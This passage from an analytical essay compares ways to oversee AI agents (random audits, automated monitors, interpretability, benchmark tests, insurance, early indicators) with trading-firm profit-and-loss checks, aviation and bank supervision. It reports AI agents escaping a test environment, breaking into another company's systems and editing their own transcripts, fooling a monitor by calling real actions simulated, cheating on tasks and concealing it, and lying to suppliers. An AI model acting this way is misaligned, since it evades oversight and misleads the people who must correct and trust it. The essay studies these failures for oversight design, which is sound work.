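The cause was also hard to identify. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. In the most serious case, involving Mythos 5, clearer evidence did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the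 incidents, so both the set-up and the models were at fault. METR is conducting its own investigation.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. An AI monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse. In the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

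The compliance staff at Société Générale made a similar mistake by passing on Kerviel's explanations instead of checking the trades. But ignoring an agent's explanations isn't always safer. In the incident with the internal research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

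## How much does good oversight depend on such a signal?

Trading firms combine a fast, objective figure with a lot of checking, so we can't tell from their record alone which of the two keeps losses down. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have offered reasons to favour one or the other. Two cases outside trading help test those reasons. Silicon Valley Bank disclosed large losses that did not reduce its reported profit, and air travel became very safe without any daily measure of safety.

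### Three answers

One answer is that fast, objective feedback makes delegation safe. Nobody can write rules for every way a task might go wrong, so managers have to learn from errors, which they can do only if they see them. A good figure also shows them failures that nobody had imagined. Knight Capital had no rule against reusing an old software flag, but its staff could see the resulting positions within minutes. If this answer is right, the main danger of giving AI agents open-ended work is that their mistakes will stay hidden and go uncorrected.

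The opposing answer is that rules, access limits and inspection provide most of the oversight, and results mainly serve as confirmation. A position limit can prevent a disaster before any loss appears. Two Sigma discovered its altered models by monitoring a database. Foster and Young showed how an unskilled manager can mimic a skilled one's returns for years. On this view, a trading firm that kept its limits and position reports but received profit figures only once a month might be nearly as safe as before. The owner of an AI agent could also do without a daily figure by restricting what the agent can reach and reading its logs.

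Results and inspection may also be complements, meaning that each is more useful when the other is present. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pieces of an agent's work contain a serious error, and staff have time to inspect 50. If they choose at random, they find 0.5 errors on average. If a quick measure flags 100 pieces that include 6 of the 10 errors, and staff inspect 50 of those at random, they find three on average. The measure is useless, however, if nobody inspects the pieces it flags.

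Inspectors who check only flagged pieces will never find the other four errors. Moving 10 of the 50 inspections to the 900 unflagged pieces barely helps, because those 10 inspections have only about a 1 in 23 chance of finding any of the four. A signal that directs inspectors well towards some failures can therefore leave others almost unwatched.

### When people can learn from results

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of expert intuition, while Gary Klein, from a rival school, was impressed by it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only if their surroundings contain regular cues to what will happen next and they can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experienced fire commanders, for example, can often tell when a building is about to collapse because burning buildings give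 warning signs and the commanders soon find out whether they were right. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

This supports the case for feedback, since an overseer also has to learn what trouble looks like, but trading is an awkward example. Kahneman and Klein treat the future price of a single share as almost unpredictable, because the price would already reflect any useful public information. A trader who picks shares gets feedback every evening but has hardly any regularity to learn from it, and a lucky trader may become overconfident.

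The staff who check the figures are probably better placed to learn. When part of a day's profit is unexplained, the cause is often a wrongly booked trade or a bad price. These causes recur, and the staff can usually confirm their guess within days. If so, daily profit and loss teaches people more about spotting errors in the book than about recognising a good strategy.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing hands between patients, which infected them and made the predictions come true. An overseer who judges an AI agent's advice by how much users like it could learn a similarly false lesson, and frequent ratings would only make the overseer more confident in it.

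*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on thousands of problems whose answers a program can check. If so, missing feedback would make agents worse at open-ended work and their overseers worse at noticing when it is done badly. But a gap in AI's performance doesn't establish that people oversee verifiable work better, and Kahneman and Klein point out that people who supervise a program that is nearly always right tend to become passive.

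### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that AI could make the difference between measurable and unmeasurable goals much more dangerous. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. But if they want to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, no quick result shows whether he has decided well. Machine learning is largely a very powerful form of trial and error, so it is far more useful for persuading Bob than for helping him decide.

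Christiano expects people to give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as company profit or the number of reported crimes. These work at first, but as the systems become more capable, they find ways to improve the number without improving what it stands for, for instance by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People notice some of this and repair the measures, but they judge the repairs by other measures. Eventually the systems may become better at managing people's impressions than people are at detecting this, and people would lose control without a single disaster to mark the moment.

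The argument partly supports the case for feedback, since one of its premises is that people can steer a powerful system only towards goals they can measure. It also implies that a fast measure of the wrong thing may be worse than no measure. The vending-machine experiments fit the first stages of the story, because some models lied to suppliers to improve their bank balance.

The obvious objection is that schools, police forces and companies have long chased convenient numbers, and people have often caught them. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) recounts how pupils' test scores in Atlanta's public schools showed extraordinary gains and losses within a single year. Investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on the 2009 tests and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. The cheating came to light because the scores moved so strangely.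 Christiano's worry is about systems capable enough to avoid leaving such traces, and the Atlanta case doesn't rule that out, since it involved people changing answers by hand.

### What another signal is worth

Economists have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which an employer sees a result but not how hard the employee worked. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when a further piece of information would let them write a better contract. Let a be the employee's action, x the result and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless when the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two parts:

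f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Only h depends on the action, and h does not contain y, so once the employer knows the result, the signal adds nothing about what the employee did. Whenever the signal does add something, it has some value, however noisy it is.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have repaired a billing system carefully or carelessly. The chance of a month without complaints is 90% after careful work and 80% after careless work. A clean month therefore raises the probability of careful work only from 50% to 53%. Charting the same complaint data by day or by region leaves it at 53%, if the timing and location of complaints don't depend on the agent's care.

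Now suppose the agent's log records whether it tested the repair on old invoices. A careful agent runs this test 95% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, whatever the later result. After a clean month, this one log entry changes the probability of careful work more than the month's results did. The probability rises to 73% if the log records the test and falls to 9% if it records no test.

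Holmström's condition explains why marking a book every second does little to help a firm judge a trader's skill. It also gives process checks a clear purpose, which is to supply information about conduct that profit and loss leaves out. The condition supports using both profit and loss and process checks, but it doesn't imply that either is enough alone.

Holmström suggests two ways to save money on checking: an employer can look for the extra signal only after a bad result, or at random. Many firms use daily profit and loss in the first way, which saves a lot of labour but would have missed JPMorgan's spoofing, because the spoofing made money. Random checks can also catch profitable misconduct, and even rare ones can deter a person if the penalty is large enough. No equivalent penalty is known to work on an AI agent, so its owner may need to check often enough to catch errors directly.

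The theorem doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and collecting the signal may cost more than that. It also concerns contracts with a risk-averse employee, and its original proof uses a mathematical shortcut that isn't always valid. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a revised condition for cases where the shortcut fails.

### Rewarding half of a job

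Tying pay to a good measure of one part of a job can lead people to do the job worse overall. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows this for an employee who divides attention between several tasks. In its example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

Suppose a software developer finishes one feature for each hour spent on features, and the employer can count them. The employer can't measure security work. The value of a day's work in dollars is

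value = 100 × √(hours on features × hours on security)

so a product with no security is worthless. The developer is content to work 8 hours a day and will follow the employer's wishes about how to spend them. Working t hours costs the developer 5 × (t − 8)² dollars in fatigue, and a bonus makes longer hours worthwhile:

| Pay | Hours on features | Hours on security | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
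| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $400 |
| Wage plus $20 per feature | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| Wage plus $20 per hour on either task, if the employer could measure both | 5 | 5 | $500 |

With the feature bonus, the developer works longer and the number of features rises from 4 to 10. A manager who looked only at that number would think the bonus had worked. Holmström and Milgrom prove that in cases like this the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer can measure one task perfectly. This result depends on the worker being able to move time freely between tasks and on the neglected task being essential. If either assumption is only partly true, the employer may keep a smaller bonus.

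The US bank Wells Fargo assessed branch managers daily and rewarded them for selling customers more products, a measure that was fast and easy to count. When the bank tightened its targets, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström cites estimates that these accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million, while it paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. More frequent measurement would not have helped, because these managers had learned to raise the count without bringing in the business it was meant to measure.

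When performance is harder to measure, employers can use rules instead of rewards. Holmström and Milgrom predict that workers will then have less freedom. They cite research which found that US electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. The employees received fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products, while the independent agents earned commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products.

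This is evidence that rules substitute for measuring results, which seems to conflict with the idea that the two are complements. Trading firms have many rules, though the theory might suggest they need few because their measures are excellent by most standards. The rules are probably there because a trader can't repay a loss of a billion dollars. An independent sales agent bears the cost of a bad month, but a bank bears nearly all of a trader's worst losses. Most AI agents are like the trader in this respect, since they own nothing they could use to pay for the damage they do.

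### Which assumptions carry over to AI systems

These models describe people who get tired, want money and dislike uncertain pay. Some of that has a rough equivalent in AI systems and some has none:

| Assumption about a human worker | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Attention given to one task is lost to another | Partly. A single run may have a fixed budget of time and computing, but the owner can pay for another run. |
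| Extra effort becomes unpleasant | No clear equivalent, though training can favour shorter work. |
| The worker dislikes risky pay | No. The owner doesn't pay the agent a salary. |
| The worker follows the employer's priorities when no bonus is at stake | It depends on how the developer trained the model. |
| The worker can raise the measure without doing the job | Yes. |

An AI agent's nearest equivalent to a bonus is the score developers use to train it. If that score rewards passing tests and ignores security, training strengthens whatever behaviour passes tests, whether or not the agent wants anything. Developers and customers reinforce this when they choose the model with the highest score.

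So the warning about partial measures applies to AI agents better than the reasoning about fatigue and risk does. Holmström describes a version of the model in which the worker can raise the measured result either by doing the job or by manipulating the measure. He notes that a person may find manipulation morally distasteful, which limits how much of it a modest bonus produces. Developers try to train a similar aversion into models, but an owner can't assume it will hold under strong pressure to score well.

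One of the remedies may be easier to apply to AI. Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving easy-to-measure tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the easy-to-measure tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. A company can't always split a human job this way, but it can cheaply run one agent to write features and another to look for security flaws. Two copies of the same model may still have the same blind spots.

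### Losses that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and their investors. Its deposits roughly tripled during 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that paid little interest. Interest rates then rose sharply. A ten-year bond that cost 100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 once investors can earn 4% on similar bonds.

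Accounting rules let a bank carry a bond at roughly its purchase cost if the bank intends and is able to hold the bond until it matures. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company carried $91.3 billion of bonds this way, and their market value was about $76.2 billion. The gap of about $15 billion was almost as large as the company's reported equity (its assets minus its debts) of $16 billion. The company disclosed the market value in its accounts but did not include the loss in its earnings, and it reported a profit of about $1.5 billion for the year.

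The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank at the federal level, published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after the failure. With the bank's announcements, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | The bank breaks its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk from time to time |
| 2020 to 2022 | Examiners notice weaknesses in how it manages this risk, but issue no formal finding in their annual examinations |
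| April 2022 | The bank changes its assumptions about how long deposits will stay, which makes the measured risk smaller |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk and plan to lower the bank's rating |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of other bonds, and seeks new capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits |
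| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

Supporters of fast feedback can argue that the losses were missing from the figure that mattered, quarterly earnings. If they had reduced earnings each quarter during 2022, directors would have had to explain them to shareholders, and the bank might have raised capital months earlier. The bonds the bank sold in March belonged to a different category, whose losses reached earnings only on sale. Depositors reacted within a day once the sale brought such a loss into earnings.

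But anyone who read the accounts could find the information, and supervisors had more than that. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did too little about the weaknesses they found. A faster figure might have helped them recognize the vulnerability. The second problem was a failure to act, as at Knight Capital, although it lasted for months rather than minutes.

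We can't tell from this case how much the accounting mattered. On the day of Silicon Valley Bank's announcement, another California bank, Silvergate, said it was closing, which may have frightened depositors. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and many of its depositors knew each other. Other banks survived despite large bond losses that didn't appear in their earnings. If Silicon Valley Bank had included its losses in earnings, the run might have started in 2022, before the bank had fixed anything. Marking positions daily makes losses harder to ignore, but a bank still needs capital to cover them.

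The review is also limited evidence about cause. According to its preface, it covers the bank's development from 2017 to 8 March 2023 but not the closure. Federal Reserve staff wrote it quickly and were reviewing their own institution. The Federal Reserve has since hired outside reviewers for a new attempt, the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has already called the collapse a failure of both supervision and bank management, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July questions whether the new review is a waste of money, and cites a news report that the contractor had asked for more time.

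### Aviation without a daily figure

Airlines have no daily measure of safety comparable to a trader's profit and loss. Regulators must approve the design of an aircraft type before it carries passengers. They also license pilots and mechanics, and require airlines to inspect or replace parts on a fixed schedule. The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by well over 90% since the 1970s.

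Airline accidents are now too rare to guide safety work from day to day. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per 5 million flights. If a change in maintenance doubled that risk, the airline would still have a 37% chance of no fatal accident in the next five years, compared with 61% if nothing had changed. Five years without a fatal accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the change was safe.

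Regulators and airlines therefore collect reports of smaller problems, such as a misheard instruction or two aircraft passing too close. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report these in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This removes one of the main reasons to hide a mistake. People file tens of thousands of reports each year, so investigators can find a dangerous pattern before anyone dies.

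Certification can fail too. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. A fault in a single sensor could cause the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and grounded them only after the second crash. The inspection was weak partly because Boeing's employees did much of it themselves, a problem that also arises when traders mark their own positions.

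Aviation's record shows that oversight can work very well without a fast measure of the final outcome. It doesn't show how much certification and reporting improved safety, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings and pilot training improved over the same decades. Aviation also had other kinds of feedback. Pilots find out at once whether a landing was rough, and regulators learned what to inspect from decades of investigations into which faults cause fatal crashes.

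That history is the hardest part to copy for AI agents. An aircraft type may fly for thirty years with few changes to its basic design, so a lesson from one incident stays useful. Developers replace AI models within months, and a new model may fail in ways that reports about the old one don't describe. Confidential reporting and outside approval could still help, but inspectors would have less time to learn what to look for.

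## Can a comparable signal be built for general AI agents?

No single measure gives the owner of a general AI agent what daily profit and loss gives a trading firm, but several measures supply part of it. They can be compared by how soon each reports a problem, what harm it covers, whether the agent can influence it, and what it costs:

| Candidate | How soon it reports | What it covers | Can the agent influence it? | Cost |
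|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human audits | Days to weeks | Frequent harm that a reader can recognise | Only through the records it leaves | Many hours of skilled work |
| Automated monitoring | Seconds to hours | Harm of the kinds the monitor looks for | Yes, if the monitor relies on the agent's own account | Low per action, plus staff to check alarms |
| Standard tests | Before the agent starts work | Situations the testers thought of | Yes, if it recognises the test | Low for each owner |
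| Insurance and liability | Months to years | Harm that someone can claim for | Very little | The premium |
| Early indicators | Weeks to months | Harm that leaves early traces | Often | Low to collect, high to validate |

### Random audits

In a random audit, a reviewer inspects actions chosen by chance. If a fraction p of actions is harmful and the reviewer recognises harm with probability r, each audit finds a case with probability p × r. The chance that n audits find at least one is

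1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

With one harmful action in 1,000, this gives:

| Reviewer's chance of recognising harm | 100 audits | 1,000 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| r = 0.5 | 5% | 39% | about 6,000 |

A reviewer who misses half the harm needs twice as many audits as one who catches all of it. At five minutes each, 3,000 audits take 250 hours. The number of audits needed barely depends on how many actions the agent takes, so 3,000 audits work about as well for ten million actions as for a hundred thousand.

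A firm that makes 100 audits a day will find its first case after about 10 days on average if r is 1, or 20 days if r is 0.5. That is much sooner than the 212 trading days a CUSUM chart took to flag a lost edge, because an auditor examines conduct directly instead of noisy profits.

Sampling works well for frequent, small harms. Suppose an agent overcharges on 1,000 of a million invoices. Once an auditor finds one overcharge, the firm can search for the same mistake elsewhere and refund the customers. But if one of a million actions deletes the only copy of the customer records, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including that action, and the reviewer would see it only after the records were gone. The owner needs to block irreversible actions or require approval before they happen, much as a trading firm sets a position limit.

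Some harm also can't be seen in the audited action. In the retirement-saving example, a single conversation may give a reviewer no reason to compare fees. For that kind of harm, r is close to zero, so more audits of the same sort hardly help.

### How much reviewers miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to r. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them but contained a hidden defect. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

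Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required check, but many of the extra checks were too general to expose the defect, and in five cases participants produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for a measured r.

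Fix rates for different defects varied widely around the average. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task. A firm with such reviewers would learn a lot about the first kind of mistake but almost nothing about the second.

Performance improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. This fits the idea that people learn from prompt feedback, though practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, reviewers will do worse in ordinary work, where they may see hundreds of correct results between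 errors. On the other hand, participants knew the tasks were an exercise, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

Over time, people may also lose the skill to review work they no longer do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect AI agents to decades of research on automation, including the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of highly automated systems get little practice for the emergencies they are there to handle. They add that if developers count approvals as success in training, tired reviewers who approve whatever reads smoothly will teach agents to write smooth summaries.

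This position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence is users' own accounts of losing attention. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes many steps that a person has to follow and authorise. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

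Of their remedies, planted errors are the most useful for building a signal, because they let a firm measure r. If a manager secretly adds 100 known errors to a reviewer's queue and the reviewer catches 40, r is about 0.4, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the same reviewer then finds three harmful actions among 3,000 real ones, the best estimate of the true number is 3 / 0.4, or 7.5. Three finds are too few for a precise estimate, but reporting the unadjusted count would make the agent look more than twice as safe as it probably is.

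The planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them before they reach a customer. They also cover only mistakes the manager can imagine. Still, they check reviewers in roughly the way that independent price verification checks traders' marks.

### Monitors that read everything

An automated monitor, usually another AI model, can read every action in an agent's log, including the rare catastrophic ones that sampling misses. A monitor that runs before an action takes effect can also block it.

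Most alarms may still be false. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of its alarms are real. Even so, a perfect human reviewer who checked 3,000 of the flagged actions would find about 250 harmful ones, compared with three in a random sample of the same size. The owner still needs some random audits to look for the 100 harmful actions the monitor missed.

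Nobody knows exactly what share of harm a monitor misses on real work, because measuring it would require a complete list of the harm. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a monitor to look for cheating in security tests and estimated its misses by running it on cases that people had already found. AISI treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cheating its tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch misses. It describes its figures as detections, not true rates.

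As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases with both overreach and deception. No agent in the documented incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents.

The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An owner therefore needs logs that the agent can't edit, just as a bank needs trade confirmations that the trader can't forge.

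In an account Henry quotes, OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time. This is OpenAI's judgement after the event, but it shows that a monitor's coverage needs to be measured as well as its accuracy. A monitor that catches 90% of harm where it runs, but runs on only half of the agents, catches 45% of the total if harm is spread evenly across agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, verified by outside evaluators. This would measure the quality of oversight rather than the amount of harm, but a regulator could at least compare it over time.

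Asking the agent takes less effort than any of these methods but is much less reliable. In the British institute's tests, models asked afterwards about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Even an unaltered log may omit a model's reasons for a decision, since the model can decide without writing them down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

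A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and researchers have begun to translate these into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two models together. One turns the numbers into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain much of the original information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

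The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so a description can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

Cost also matters because a monitor has to run on every action. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A check that costs as much as the agent's own work would double the owner's bill. A cheap first check can pass a small share of actions to a more expensive one, but actions that the first check misses never reach the second.

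### Standard tests

A firm can also give every new model the same set of tasks and count how often it misbehaves. The firm gets the result before the agent does any real work, which is sooner than it could get any profit figure.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared between teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report this. Gray Swan has run this cheating test on 20 models, including these:

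| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's score. If every run were independent, a tester would need about 740 runs of each model for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8%. The real number is higher because runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome.

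These rates do not measure harm in use. Roughly,

harm = number of tasks × share of tasks that offer a chance to cheat × cheating rate × average harm per case

and the test estimates only the third factor, for the testers' own choice of situations. Suppose a tenth of real tasks offer a chance to cheat. A model that cheats 0.8% of the time and handles a million tasks a day will cheat 800 times. A model that cheats 8% of the time but handles only 20,000 tasks will cheat 160 times. The model with the better score produces five times as many cases, simply because people use it more.

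The last factor can also change. According to The Decoder, Britain's institute warns that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often, because they may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect.

The rate also depends on the wording of the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 runs and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five runs. This was a small test posted on a public forum, but the change is too large to be chance. The original result may reflect the ambiguity of the instruction as much as the model's honesty, although ambiguity is a weaker excuse for not disclosing the program.

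Both human and AI judges can miss cheating. Testers can reduce this error by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a standard set of programming and computer tasks. Like planting errors for human reviewers, this method tests only for what was planted, and agents may find other shortcuts.

An agent could also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of models' training data. This makes memorised answers less likely, but a model could still suspect that it is being tested. The company pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, as Faisal notes, so it is only partly independent of them.

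### Could insurers put a price on the harm?

Insurance comes closest to a mark because it puts a present price on possible future harm. Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a claim for $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, and an insurer would charge that plus its costs and a profit. For an agent with half the risk, the premium should be at least $25,000 lower. The firm would see the difference in its budget, and the agent could do little to alter it.

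Insurance premiums are informative about an agent's risk only if the insurer can estimate that risk. With N past claims, the error in the estimated claim rate is about 1/√N of the rate itself. An insurer with 500 customers and a 1% annual claim rate would receive about five claims a year. After five years it would have 25 claims and an error of 20%, but its customers would have replaced their agents several times by then. If 20% of customers made a claim each year, the insurer would have 100 claims and an error of 10% after the first year. Premiums can therefore be informative about frequent, quickly discovered losses, such as mistaken refunds, but provide little information about rare disasters.

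Claims also arrive late. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Fifteen months later, in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. Few people would pursue a sum that small, so most mistakes of this kind never become claims.

Small losses can reveal serious weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a real vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Claude lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, and people found it easy to manipulate. An insurer would probably never hear of a loss that small, because most business policies have a deductible of a few thousand dollars.

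Someone also has to be liable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem in regulation, because one company may develop the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it. The same division can make an insurance premium a less clear signal. If the firm using the agent pays for a flaw in the model, the developer has less reason to fix it.

Insurers have responded in opposite ways. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. In Armilla's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy depends on somebody having measured the chatbot's accuracy, so it does not replace performance testing. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026.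 A policy with one of these exclusions contains no price for the excluded harm.

Premiums may be misleading because customers' losses may not be independent. If 500 firms use the same model, one flaw could produce 500 claims in the same week. Insurers must hold capital against that possibility, so a high premium may reflect a model's popularity rather than a high error rate. An insurer can still improve oversight by requiring audits and restricted access before it offers cover. The useful information then comes mainly from the audits, and the premium is a reason to take them seriously.

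### Checking an early indicator

The remaining option is to look for early signs of later harm, such as complaints or code that people soon have to rework. These are easy to collect, but counting them can mislead when the total number of tasks is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and rates 3.4% of them as severe. The reports are unverified, an AI model labelled them, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. If the number of reports doubled next year, agents might have become worse, or twice as many people might be using them.

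To find out whether an indicator predicts harm, an owner has to choose it in advance, record it for every task, and then follow all the tasks, or a random sample, for long enough to see the outcome. Following only the tasks that drew complaints would leave no comparison. Suppose a company tracks 10,000 changes that an agent made to its software:

| | Changes | Serious failures within a year | Failure rate |
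|---|---|---|---|
| Reworked in the first month | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Not reworked | 9,500 | 60 | 0.6% |

Early rework is a useful warning here, since it raises the risk nearly thirteenfold. But 60 of the 100 failures happened without early rework, so a low rework rate would not show that the agent was safe.

An indicator can also look useless because staff act on its warnings. If staff investigated every reworked change and prevented 30 of those 40 failures, only 2% of the reworked changes would fail. Someone who counted only failures would greatly underestimate how well rework predicted them. The company therefore has to count the serious defects that staff found and repaired as well as the failures.

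The result may not last. Owners who reward an agent for avoiding complaints may get fewer complaints without getting less harm, so they need to repeat the comparison after making an indicator a target. It also takes a year to learn whether an indicator predicts harm a year ahead. By then the owner may be using a different model, for which rework may not predict harm in the same way.

Sometimes the owner can make the harm appear early. If the company with the unreadable backups had tried to restore a few files every Friday, it would have learned of the mistake within a week instead of after fourteen months.
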